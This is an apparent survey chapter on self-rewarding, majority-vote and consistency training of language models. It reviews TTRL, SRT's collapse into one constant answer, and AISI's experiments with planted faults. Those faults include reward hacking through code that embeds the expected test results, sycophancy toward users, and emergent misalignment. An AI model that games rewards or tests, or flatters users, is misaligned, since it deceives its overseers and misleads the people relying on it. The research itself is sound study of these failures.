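*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of score within one version of the model, rather than one kind across two versions as CREAM does. One score comes from asking the model which answer is better. The other is the implicit DPO reward, which is based on how training has changed the answers' probabilities.

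Under plain self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round. If their errors were independent, agreement on exactly half would mean that at least one was no better than guessing. This fits another finding, that when the model gave an explicit verdict on a benchmark pair, it was right only about 50% of the time.

Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), adds a loss that pushes the two judges towards the same confident prediction when at least one of them already has more than 70% confidence. It then applies DPO only to pairs on which the judges agree, so unlike CREAM, it accepts or rejects individual labels. The researchers also averaged the explicit verdicts over two grading prompts and both orders of the answers, and penalised long answers in some rounds.

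After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding gave 10.7% with explicit verdicts and 14.2% with the implicit reward. Using an external reward model gave 15.9%, though that model's training data didn't include answers from these models.

Zhou and colleagues also checked the judges against a benchmark with known preferences. The labels on which the two judges agreed were more accurate than either judge's labels alone. This is better evidence that agreement signals correct labels than anything in the CREAM experiments, because it tests the agreed labels themselves. However, each method was scored only on the pairs for which it gave a valid label, and these pairs differed between methods, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable.

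With a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the labels that the two judges agreed on became more accurate from round to round under SCIR but gradually less accurate under plain self-rewarding. So training the judges to agree doesn't necessarily make their agreement useless as a sign of correctness. It still could if they shared a bias, because they use the same weights and the added loss rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

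Length is a likely example of such a bias. Under plain self-rewarding, Mistral-7B-Instruct's unadjusted win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds, while its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-adjusted rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and then fell to 24.0%. Much of the apparent progress therefore reflected a preference for longer answers. SCIR counters this preference with an explicit length penalty rather than relying on the two judges to expose it.

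An ablation repeated the third round with one part of the method removed at a time. The full method raised the adjusted win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. The rate reached 22.4% without the agreement filter and 22.7% without the loss that makes the judges agree. The filter helped, but about three fifths of the round's gain remained without it.

*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, makes each model version less dependent on the previous one instead of measuring their agreement. It resets the reward model to random weights before each round, so a mistake can reach the next version only through the pseudo-labels. Human-labelled comparisons stay in the training data throughout, and the method calibrates its confidence in pseudo-labels using only these comparisons.

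## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the majority-vote training discussed earlier. Each step works as follows:

1. The current model writes 64 answers to each problem in a batch.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Of the 64 answers, 32 go into training. Those that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
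4. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The updated model votes on the next batch.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, independently developed almost the same procedure and called it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). The main difference is that Zuo and colleagues train on the unlabelled test problems themselves, whereas Shafayat and colleagues mostly train on one large set of problems and test on others.

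Every update produces a new version, so each version has already trained on its predecessors' labels when it produces its own. These runs have hundreds of such rounds, compared with five in the longest CREAM experiment, so they are a better guide to the long-term effects of the process. The reward also directly measures agreement among a single version's answers.

### Large gains without labels

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set of 500. On MATH-500, its progress closely followed that of a model trained on the true answers to the same problems.

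After a smaller model trained on AMC, another set of competition problems, its single answers were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its initial majority vote over 16 answers. Accuracy could not have risen above that of the initial vote if the model's answers to each problem had changed independently of the others. Zuo and colleagues infer that later versions supply better labels. The result fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that most of the change in a model's output on one problem comes from its training on others.

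Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematical skill. On the easiest level of MATH-500, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average length of its answers fell from 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original answers may have been cut off before reaching a result. An unfinished answer can't match any label, so the majority-vote reward penalises it even when the label is wrong.

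### Correct rewards from wrong labels

Majority labels on hard problems are often wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority labels were correct on 37% of problems. Yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given.

A wrong majority label can still give a wrong answer the correct reward, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15 and the model writes 20 answers. Four say 12, two say 15, and the other 14 are wrong and all different. The label is 12, but the 14 scattered answers still earn 0, as they should, so 14 of the 20 rewards are correct. The model's answers on AIME were similarly scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of the total.

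The 92% is a modest result, because about 87% of the model's answers on AIME were wrong before training, and a rule that gave every answer 0 would have been right that often. In the example, the two right answers also earn 0, so the update makes them less likely, along with the scattered wrong ones, and makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely. Penalising scattered mistakes therefore doesn't help the model solve this problem. It can help with other problems if the scattered answers share a fault, such as careless arithmetic or a failure to finish, and the model learns to avoid it.

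He and colleagues found some evidence that training on one problem can correct a model's answers to others. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on one problem at a time, rewarding it for confidence rather than for matching a vote. In 25 such runs, the model's default answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the other 22, training only reinforced its default answer. They then trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the best-rewarded answers were mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two problems outside the training set. These were the same two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

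Lucky hits require several possible wrong answers. In a choice between two, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, so lucky hits can't occur with the preference labels of a self-rewarding judge. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, falls in between. All six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison gained least on GPQA out of the four test sets, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The subject may also have mattered, since two of the six models specialise in mathematics.

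*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses penalties more deliberately. Voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak, so its method accepts a majority answer as a positive label only under strict conditions. It also adds negative labels to rule out other answers.

### A peak and then a collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, with 32 answers to each. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from AIME competitions before 2024, and 17,398 from the more difficult DAPO collection. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with true answers.

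At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the base model's average accuracy, whichever training set was used. When trained on MATH or the older AIME problems, the model reached essentially the same peak as it did with true answers. When trained on DAPO, its accuracy at first rose as quickly as with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. SRT's best accuracy with DAPO was about 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached.

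As accuracy collapsed, agreement among the model's samples jumped, and the reward rose with it. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Zhang and colleagues had described this extreme case in theory, in which a model earns the full reward by giving one answer to everything. Successive versions in this state would also agree with each other almost perfectly.

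The decline began before the model had seen the whole training set once, since 600 steps of 16 problems cover only 9,600 of the 17,398. Repeated training on the same wrong labels therefore can't explain it. The model must have learned a habit that carried over to new problems. On MATH, which is easier, a similar collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

He et al. found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO. They varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and the model eventually got worse in nearly every run. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Rewarding an answer's total probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty about each token led to repetitive text. Runs that used majority voting were among the slowest to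 decline.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to coupling between training problems. Theories that treat each problem separately can't explain why the collapse depends on the number of problems. In one set of experiments, removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But in a neural network, the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still fell. So the carry-over between problems that makes wrong labels tolerable early in training may also spread harmful behavior later.

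Small training sets seem safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suspect the model reached a stable majority on each problem before it could learn a shortcut that worked for all of them. Training also effectively stops once every sample matches the majority. But the improvement over the base model's majority vote was limited.

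### Frozen and moving labellers

Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking the base model's majority answer to every problem before training and using those answers as fixed labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's.

When the labels change with the model, the model can increase its reward either by solving problems or by making its answers more alike. With frozen labels, a model that gave the same answer to every problem would get very little reward, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem. Freezing therefore removes the incentive to collapse to a single answer, but it doesn't correct the base model's wrong majority answers, which are the *B* in Wang and colleagues' equation for majority votes.

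The similar accuracy suggests that fresh labels from later versions added little, although Zuo and colleagues consider improving labels one of the main reasons TTRL works. Both groups could be right about their own setting. TTRL trains on the test problems, so better labels for those problems directly improve the score, whereas SRT's main experiments tested the model on other problems.

The experiment also suggests checking labels against the base model rather than a neighbouring version. After SRT's collapse, neighbouring versions would agree with each other on almost everything, but they would disagree with the base model on almost every problem. The base model never trained on its successors' labels, so their errors can't have influenced its answers. However, disagreement with the base model is only a sign that the answers have changed, because a later version that had corrected thousands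 of mistakes would also disagree with it often.

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, and found that the training step with the highest accuracy on these problems was close to the best step for the other test sets. Developers could therefore label a small sample and stop training when accuracy on it peaks.

Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the base model's true accuracy or by how often it gave its own majority answer. Training on either selection prevented a collapse for three passes through the data and gave accuracy comparable to training on the full set with true answers. Agreement was thus a useful guide to which problems to train on when it was measured before the model was rewarded for agreeing with itself.

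### How right answers disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through TTRL to see when wrong majorities take over. The "correct-answer extinction window" is the early period in which the right answer is still competitive, before a wrong majority suppresses it. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training.

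They detect the window with the flip rate, which is the share of a problem's last five votes in which the winning answer changed. It measures disagreement between successive versions and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The flip rate rises early in training, while answers compete, and then drops as one of them wins, before the model's accuracy visibly falls.

For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but 3.3% after the flip rate fell. These figures presumably cover only the problems that went wrong, because the model's overall score was much higher. On such problems, agreement between versions rose as an error became entrenched. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that an error has become entrenched, because the rate is also low on problems the model can solve from the start.

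The table shows what happened to the problems in each test set under TTRL. It omits the few that fit none of these descriptions.

| Model and test set | Right throughout | Accuracy fell | Wrong at the start and still mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 2.8% | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 24.1% | 15.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 6.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 63.0% | 15.8% | 20.2% |
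| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 48.2% | 2.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 76.7% |

The last column counts problems on which fewer than 15% of the model's early answers were right. A wrong answer will usually have won the vote on these problems, so the column roughly shows how false majorities increase with difficulty.

Accuracy fell most often on MATH-500, the easiest set, because it can fall only on problems a model could already solve. Lin and colleagues think the danger is greatest on problems that are moderately hard for a model, where it can produce a plausible wrong answer that attracts a majority but can't recover from it. Training length may matter just as much. At eight problems per step, their 30 passes through MATH-500 took about 1,900 steps, while 60 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024 took about 225.

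Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides this damage. In their analysis of three models on two test sets, 21.6% of problems went from right to wrong and only 0.7% were newly learned. But the two categories have very different thresholds, and a problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%. A problem that improves from 30% to 90% is classed as little changed.

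The figures for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile. Weighting the reported change in each category by the category's size implies that average accuracy fell by about 36 points, yet the reported test score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The test score may come from an earlier checkpoint, in which case an ordinary accuracy test at the end of training would have shown the drop.

The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, changes training in three ways. While a problem's winning answer keeps changing, the method reduces the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the votes on a contested problem have settled on a confident winner, the method skips that problem most of the time.

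With this method, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell on 28.0% of MATH-500 problems, down from 60.2%. The model's average score across four test sets rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2%. However, none of the three rules distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the method also skips contested problems even when the model has settled on the right answer. Lower rewards and skipped updates also mean less training, so part of the benefit may come from postponing the collapse.

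### Recovering a right answer that lost the vote

Majority voting counts only the final answers and ignores how the model reached them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it also discards every answer outside the majority, however well reasoned.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, try to recover right answers that lost the vote. Their method links samples that reach the same final answer, and makes a link stronger if the two samples contain similar reasoning and the model was confident in both. An algorithm then looks for the group of samples with the strongest mutual support. It starts with equal weight on every sample, which favours larger groups. If *n* samples give the right answer and a larger number *m* give the same wrong one, the right group wins only if its links are stronger by a factor of more than

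(m − 1) / (n − 1)

With 8 right samples against 24 wrong ones, the links between right samples must be about 3.3 times as strong as those between wrong samples for the right answer to win. Similar reasoning alone will rarely be enough, but confidence can help. In the reported measurements, the model was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, by enough to multiply the required factor by about 0.29, bringing it just below 1. The 8 right samples could therefore win even if their reasoning was no more alike than that of the wrong samples.

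The comparison of training methods covered 42 pairings of seven models with six test sets, two of which are subsets of MATH-500. CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for plain majority voting. Using only similarity raised it by about 19.5 points and using only confidence by about 20.5, so neither did much better than voting alone.

CoRE's advantage of 1.3 points is small next to the gain from voting. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where CoRE scored 7.5 points higher than plain voting, which left the model less accurate than before training. GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers can easily concentrate on one of them. But Qwen3-8B scored 4.6 points lower with CoRE than with voting on the same questions. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that confidence can mislead when a model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers, and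 training on wrong majorities tends to cause this overconfidence.

Majority voting can also suppress correct answers when a problem has more than one. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested TTRL on such problems, including reconstructing three-dimensional structures. In several settings on that task, models trained with TTRL were almost always right but kept giving the same solution. The two Qwen3 models found only 9% of the valid solutions on average. In such cases, successive versions could agree closely and every label could be correct, even though the model had stopped producing most of the other correct answers.

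The researchers' alternative judges an answer's correctness separately from its popularity. The model checks each distinct answer by working backwards from it and comparing what it implies with the problem's conditions. Rare answers that pass earn a larger reward. Trained this way, the two Qwen3 models found 28% and 57% of the valid solutions on the reconstruction task. On a set of mathematics problems, the new method found more solutions than TTRL but fewer than the untrained model.

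### Checking votes with code

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) supplement the majority vote with outside evidence. For each sampled answer, a second language model writes a short program to compute the result from the problem statement, and a code interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the sampled answer, that answer counts as several votes. Counting it as five worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

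The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, though five points on AIME is only one and a half problems. The extra votes changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 5.4% of AIME problems. The rate was lowest on AIME, the hardest set, perhaps because extra votes can't help when hardly any sample is right.

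The improvement doesn't seem to come from a stronger model supplying the answers, since the second model could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself. It judged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers correctly about 73% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME with the code interpreter and 18.3% without it. When Liao and colleagues had three models write the programs for their own answers, all three did better than with TTRL but worse than with the outside verifier. Because the verdicts are unreliable, giving verified answers extra weight worked better than discarding all the others.

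Logic puzzles gave the clearest result. Each puzzle has two characters, and each is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. With only four possible answers, wrong votes can easily concentrate on one. An untrained Qwen model solved 52.1% of the puzzles, and TTRL reduced this to 48.6%. Training raised it to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the answers.

An outside check is much less useful if it copies the answer. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters, the average score of the model they were training fell to 14.3%, below TTRL's 15.7%. The small verifier often failed to recompute the result as instructed and instead wrote a program that printed the answer it had received. In the notation used earlier, *q* is close to 1 for such a check, because it confirms wrong answers about as often as right ones.

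## Experiments with faults planted in the model beforehand

Researchers could tell when a model trained on its own majority answers to mathematics problems had settled on a wrong one, because the problems have answer keys. Much of the behaviour that developers worry about has no answer key, so researchers can plant a fault instead. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) until it misbehaves in a chosen way, apply the training method they want to test, and measure the misbehaviour before and after. Because they chose the fault, they know which stable behaviour is wrong. They call the faulty model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

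In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this design to consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to agree with itself. AISI is interested in consistency training because it might extend other training methods to tasks where the truth is hard to measure, but warns that some versions could make models behave in ways people don't want (misalignment).

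### Four faults and seven methods

The researchers planted four faults, one per model:

- **Reward hacking.** The model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that simply contains the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions too.
- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer. It learned this from about 20 arithmetic examples in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it.
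- **Spurious correlation.** The model rates a restaurant review as positive because the review mentions the ambiance.

The experiments used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Running the process with five random seeds for each of the five smaller models and one for each of the two largest produced 108 faulty models.

Five of the consistency methods have the faulty model label new prompts and then train it on those labels. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability. Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures and has a small outside model choose one. Multi-view consistency asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the plain one only if at least one of the others means the same. Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft. Self-rewarding has the model score its answer and put the score before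 the answer. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' method, it does not choose between competing answers.

The other two methods, BCT and ACT, use pairs of prompts. One prompt is plain, and the other adds a cue that tends to trigger the fault, such as a wrong answer from the user. BCT trains the model to respond to the second prompt as it does to the first, and ACT trains it to have the same internal activations on both.

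### What happened to the faults

The table shows how often each fault became less common. The counts for the two groups of methods are sums of the paper's results for individual methods.

| Fault | Average rate before | Fell with the five labelling methods | Fell with BCT and ACT | Fell in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 72 of 135 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 77 of 120 runs | 38 of 40 runs | 72% |
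| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 66 of 133 runs | 20 of 40 runs | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 34 of 134 runs | 9 of 40 runs | 25% |

(The paper's text counts 602 runs, but its tables add up to 682, apparently because the text counts 80 runs for BCT and ACT together when there were 80 for each.)

So consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, usually failed to reduce sycophancy, and had no regular effect on spurious correlations. But the 63% for reward hacking owes a lot to BCT and ACT. With the labelling methods alone, reward hacking fell in 53% of runs. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each reduced it in 20 of 27 runs, and the other three methods in fewer than half. (The paper gives both 80% and 74% for those two methods, because the higher figure leaves out the largest models.)

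BCT and ACT may also have reduced faults partly by damaging the models, since a model that can no longer do a task may not be able to game it either. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, models scored 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, barely better than guessing, compared with about 52% after the labelling methods. The size of this difference is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by model gives much lower scores for the labelling methods as well.

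Sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, but it didn't necessarily rise in the other 75%, which include any runs with no change. Some models probably started close to 100%, where sycophancy had little room to rise. With the labelling methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points across the five smaller models, nearly all of it from one model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction training, it rose by 19.8 points, which accounts for about 4.0 points of the average.

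In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that earlier training on human feedback protects against this fault. That's plausible, but the contrast comes from a single pair of models.

The model's starting behaviour also matters for BCT and ACT. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported that this kind of training makes models less sycophantic. As Africa and Mani point out, those models usually answered the plain prompts well, so training copied good behaviour to the prompts with cues. In a model with planted sycophancy, the answers to the plain prompts are often already sycophantic.

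### Selection by score

Several of these methods score candidate answers and keep the best one. Africa and Mani ask when this makes a fault more common. For a given prompt, let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score *s* shows the fault:

η(s) = P(fault | score = s)

If η rises with the score, the best-scoring of *k* answers is at least as likely to show the fault as a single random answer, and increasing *k* never lowers that risk. If η falls with the score, the opposite holds. If η is constant, selection doesn't change the risk.

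Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer has the fault 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers comes from the high-scoring half unless all three score low, a 7/8 chance, so it has the fault 57.5% of the time. The highest-scoring of 16 has it almost 60% of the time.

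We can also use agreement with the previous version as the score. For a choice between two answers, η is then lower for labels on which the versions agree only when *r* is greater than *q*, meaning that the second version is more likely to repeat a right label than a wrong one.

In most of the cases that Africa and Mani measured, η varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70B Llama with diverse decoding, it ranged from 47% to 56%. A slope that small can't explain large effects, such as the average 27.7-point fall in reward hacking when the smaller models trained with diverse decoding. It could explain the change in sycophancy, which was only a few points in most models.

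Varying the number of candidates gave a similar answer. In a reward-hacking Llama model, self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22.0% with one candidate, which involves no selection, and by nothing with eight. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6% with one candidate and increased it by 9.8% with two. (It's unclear whether these are percentage points, because the paper gives starting rates of both 22.8% and about 76% for this model.)

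The curve for reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8B Llama did have a clear slope, with the highest-scoring answers showing the fault least often. By Africa and Mani's own theorem, this means selection should reduce the fault, and reward hacking in that model did fall, by 14.9 points on average. But they read the slope as a sign that selection would amplify the fault.

They conclude that selection is not the main cause of most effects. They think it matters more that the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output, whichever candidates the method picks. The evidence is indirect. When they replaced half the labels with those of an ordinary 8B Llama, the reduction in reward hacking doubled, from 19.5% to 39.0%. When they used labels from a stronger 70B model instead, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The source of the labels clearly mattered, but a more capable labeller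 didn't give better results.

### What an agreement filter adds

Africa and Mani ran a control called greedy self-training to separate the effect of consistency from the effect of training on the model's own output. The model gives its most probable answer to each prompt, and every answer becomes a label, with no scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell in 70% of the 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so neither improvement requires a check for consistency.

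Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average under the control, whereas four of the five labelling methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that the increase comes from scoring and selection. But the control did not reliably reduce sycophancy, which fell in only 30% of its runs, close to the 25% for the consistency methods.

Multi-view consistency is the closest of the seven methods to a filter based on agreement. Like the control, it uses the model's most probable answers. The main difference is that it discards an answer if neither of the other formats gives one with the same meaning. In matched runs, it left sycophancy 7.2 points higher than the control did. A possible explanation is that a sycophantic model flatters the user in every format but corrects the user only in some, so the filter keeps the flattery and discards some of the corrections. A difference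 that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and Africa and Mani compared several methods without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence that a filter for agreement can favour a fault, though it is the most direct evidence in the study.

Using a separately trained reward model to choose among the candidate answers didn't prevent the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. A reward model can be independent of the model it checks and still score the same agreeable answers highly.

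### Brittle and coherent faults

Africa and Mani attribute the split between faults to how stable each one is. Training the model to be consistent tends to remove a brittle fault, which takes different forms or appears with one prompt and not another, but it reinforces a coherent fault, which looks much the same every time. They found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise. The reward hacks varied widely. Some repeated the same question to inflate a count, and others guessed at test cases.

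They also compared the labels that an 8B and a 70B Llama gave to the same prompts, using symmetric KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was roughly ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

This account fits *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, in which Wilson and colleagues found that training still moves in the right direction when errors in the rewards are random, but not when they are systematic. When a shared rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the update pointed away from the one that true rewards would have given.

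The account is less secure, though, as an explanation of Africa and Mani's results. The tenfold difference is between two models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether one model's fault survives a change of prompt or sample. It also covers only two of the four faults. Africa and Mani treat emergent misalignment as brittle, yet they define it as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior". In the 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. They suggest that larger models hack more coherently, but they didn't measure this. If we call a fault brittle because training removed it, no result could contradict the account. A fair test would measure each fault's stability first and then predict what training will do.

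Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that how researchers plant a behaviour affects what they later conclude about tools for inspecting a model's internals. They found that DPO changed the original model less than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Africa and Mani planted all their faults by supervised fine-tuning.

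Measuring only the planted fault can miss other damage. On StrongREJECT, a test of how far models comply with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Lower scores are safer, although one passage in the paper's appendix mistakenly describes the increase as an improvement.

### From one round to many

Africa and Mani tested agreement across samples, formats and prompts. They ran only one round of labelling and retraining and didn't compare the labels of successive versions, so their percentages don't directly measure agreement between versions. The same reasoning still applies to versions, because a filter helps only if the fault is less stable than correct behaviour across whatever the filter compares. A model that flatters users in every format will probably still flatter them after a round of training on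 its own answers.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed seven planted traits across model versions in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The traits included sycophancy, misalignment, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone called "bliss". Each version generated the training data for the next, and GPT-4o mini rated the strength of the trait on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it gained at least 15 points by the fourth round or later.

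With supervised fine-tuning, the researchers restarted from the original, trait-free model in every round, so the trait could survive only through the generated data. It mostly persisted or faded. In a related set of 270 trials, where models wrote and trained on free-form documents, they found only 12 cases of amplification. Most of the amplification under supervised fine-tuning was also hard to reproduce. In one case where sycophancy had grown, it grew again in 5 of 10 repeats with new random seeds, and in none when they also retrained the first faulty model.

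Persistence alone is a problem for cross-version agreement. With enough training data, bliss stayed at about the same level for at least 20 rounds. Twenty successive versions would have shared a mystical tone because each had learned it from the one before.

DPO gave a different result when each round continued training from the latest version. The winning answers came from that version and the losing ones from the original model. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest release. Superstitious optimism and bliss often grew from round to round, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Some growth is expected because the pairs reward moving away from the original model. But when the researchers restarted training from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one setting where it still occurred, it stopped after the second round.

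Self-rewarding training also continues from the latest version, so it resembles the riskier setup. The resemblance is loose because a self-rewarding judge picks the answer that appears better, which can be one without the fault. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait.

Restarting may not be enough if biased data keep arriving. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed fresh, unbiased real examples with biased synthetic ones in each round. The bias still grew, with predicted salaries rising for male candidates and falling for female ones.

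### Stable training on a wrong signal

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, planted the fault in the training signal rather than in the model. (A different group wrote *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*.) They prove that, in a simple case, training can look healthy while the model moves away from the truth. If a constant error *b* is added to every gradient, training converges to the point where the true gradient equals −*b* instead of zero. For example, if the true loss is (θ − 3)²/2 and *b* is 1, training settles at θ = 2 instead of 3.

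The reinforcement learning experiments used simulated walking robots. The robots trained normally for a million steps before the researchers introduced a bias. In one version, they subtracted 1 from every reward. An episode ended when the robot fell, so this made staying upright less worthwhile. Performance on the true reward fell by 30% to 42%.

In another version, Zhang and colleagues took the estimate of how much better an action was than expected and reversed its sign with probability *p*. On average, this multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2*p*, which weakens it at *p* = 0.3, cancels it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0.7. After a million biased steps, a one-legged robot's performance had fallen by 21%, 84% and 98% respectively. The model kept updating and didn't diverge, which they acknowledge is a weaker finding than that training had stabilised.

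The language model experiment gives clearer evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on school mathematics, and the correct final answer was then replaced with 1.25 times its value in problems that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. The other problems kept their correct answers.

| Biased training steps | Training loss | Accuracy on affected problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
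| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 5.8% | 69.9% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

Training would have looked successful to someone watching only the loss. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure agreement between checkpoints, but the accuracy figures imply that the checkpoints at 3,000 and 5,000 steps were both wrong on at least 87% of the affected problems. If both had learned to multiply by 1.25, they would usually have given the same wrong answer.

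The researchers also tried a version with feedback. After 200 steps of biased training, the model answered the affected training problems at regular intervals, and its answers helped determine whether each problem's next label was the correct solution or the biased one. By step 1,700, the loss had fallen from 0.246 to 0.022, and accuracy on the affected problems had fallen from 67.1% to 13.4%.

In image classification, the effect depended heavily on the kind of bias. A small, slightly brighter square on every training picture of a car gave the network a shortcut. The training loss kept falling, but after 20 or more epochs, accuracy on unmarked cars had dropped from about 90% to around 60%. Randomly changing half of the car labels left accuracy above 91%. When the label changes were based on the network's predictions and designed to reinforce its mistakes, average accuracy ended between 23%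 and 50%, with large differences between runs.

The condition closest to ordinary self-training was mostly harmless on that dataset. After each epoch, the researchers took the 7.5% of pictures the network was least certain about and replaced their labels with its top predictions. Over 50 epochs, they relabelled about 70% of the training set, yet accuracy on cars was still 92%. Many of the new labels were presumably right, since the network was already accurate when the relabelling began.

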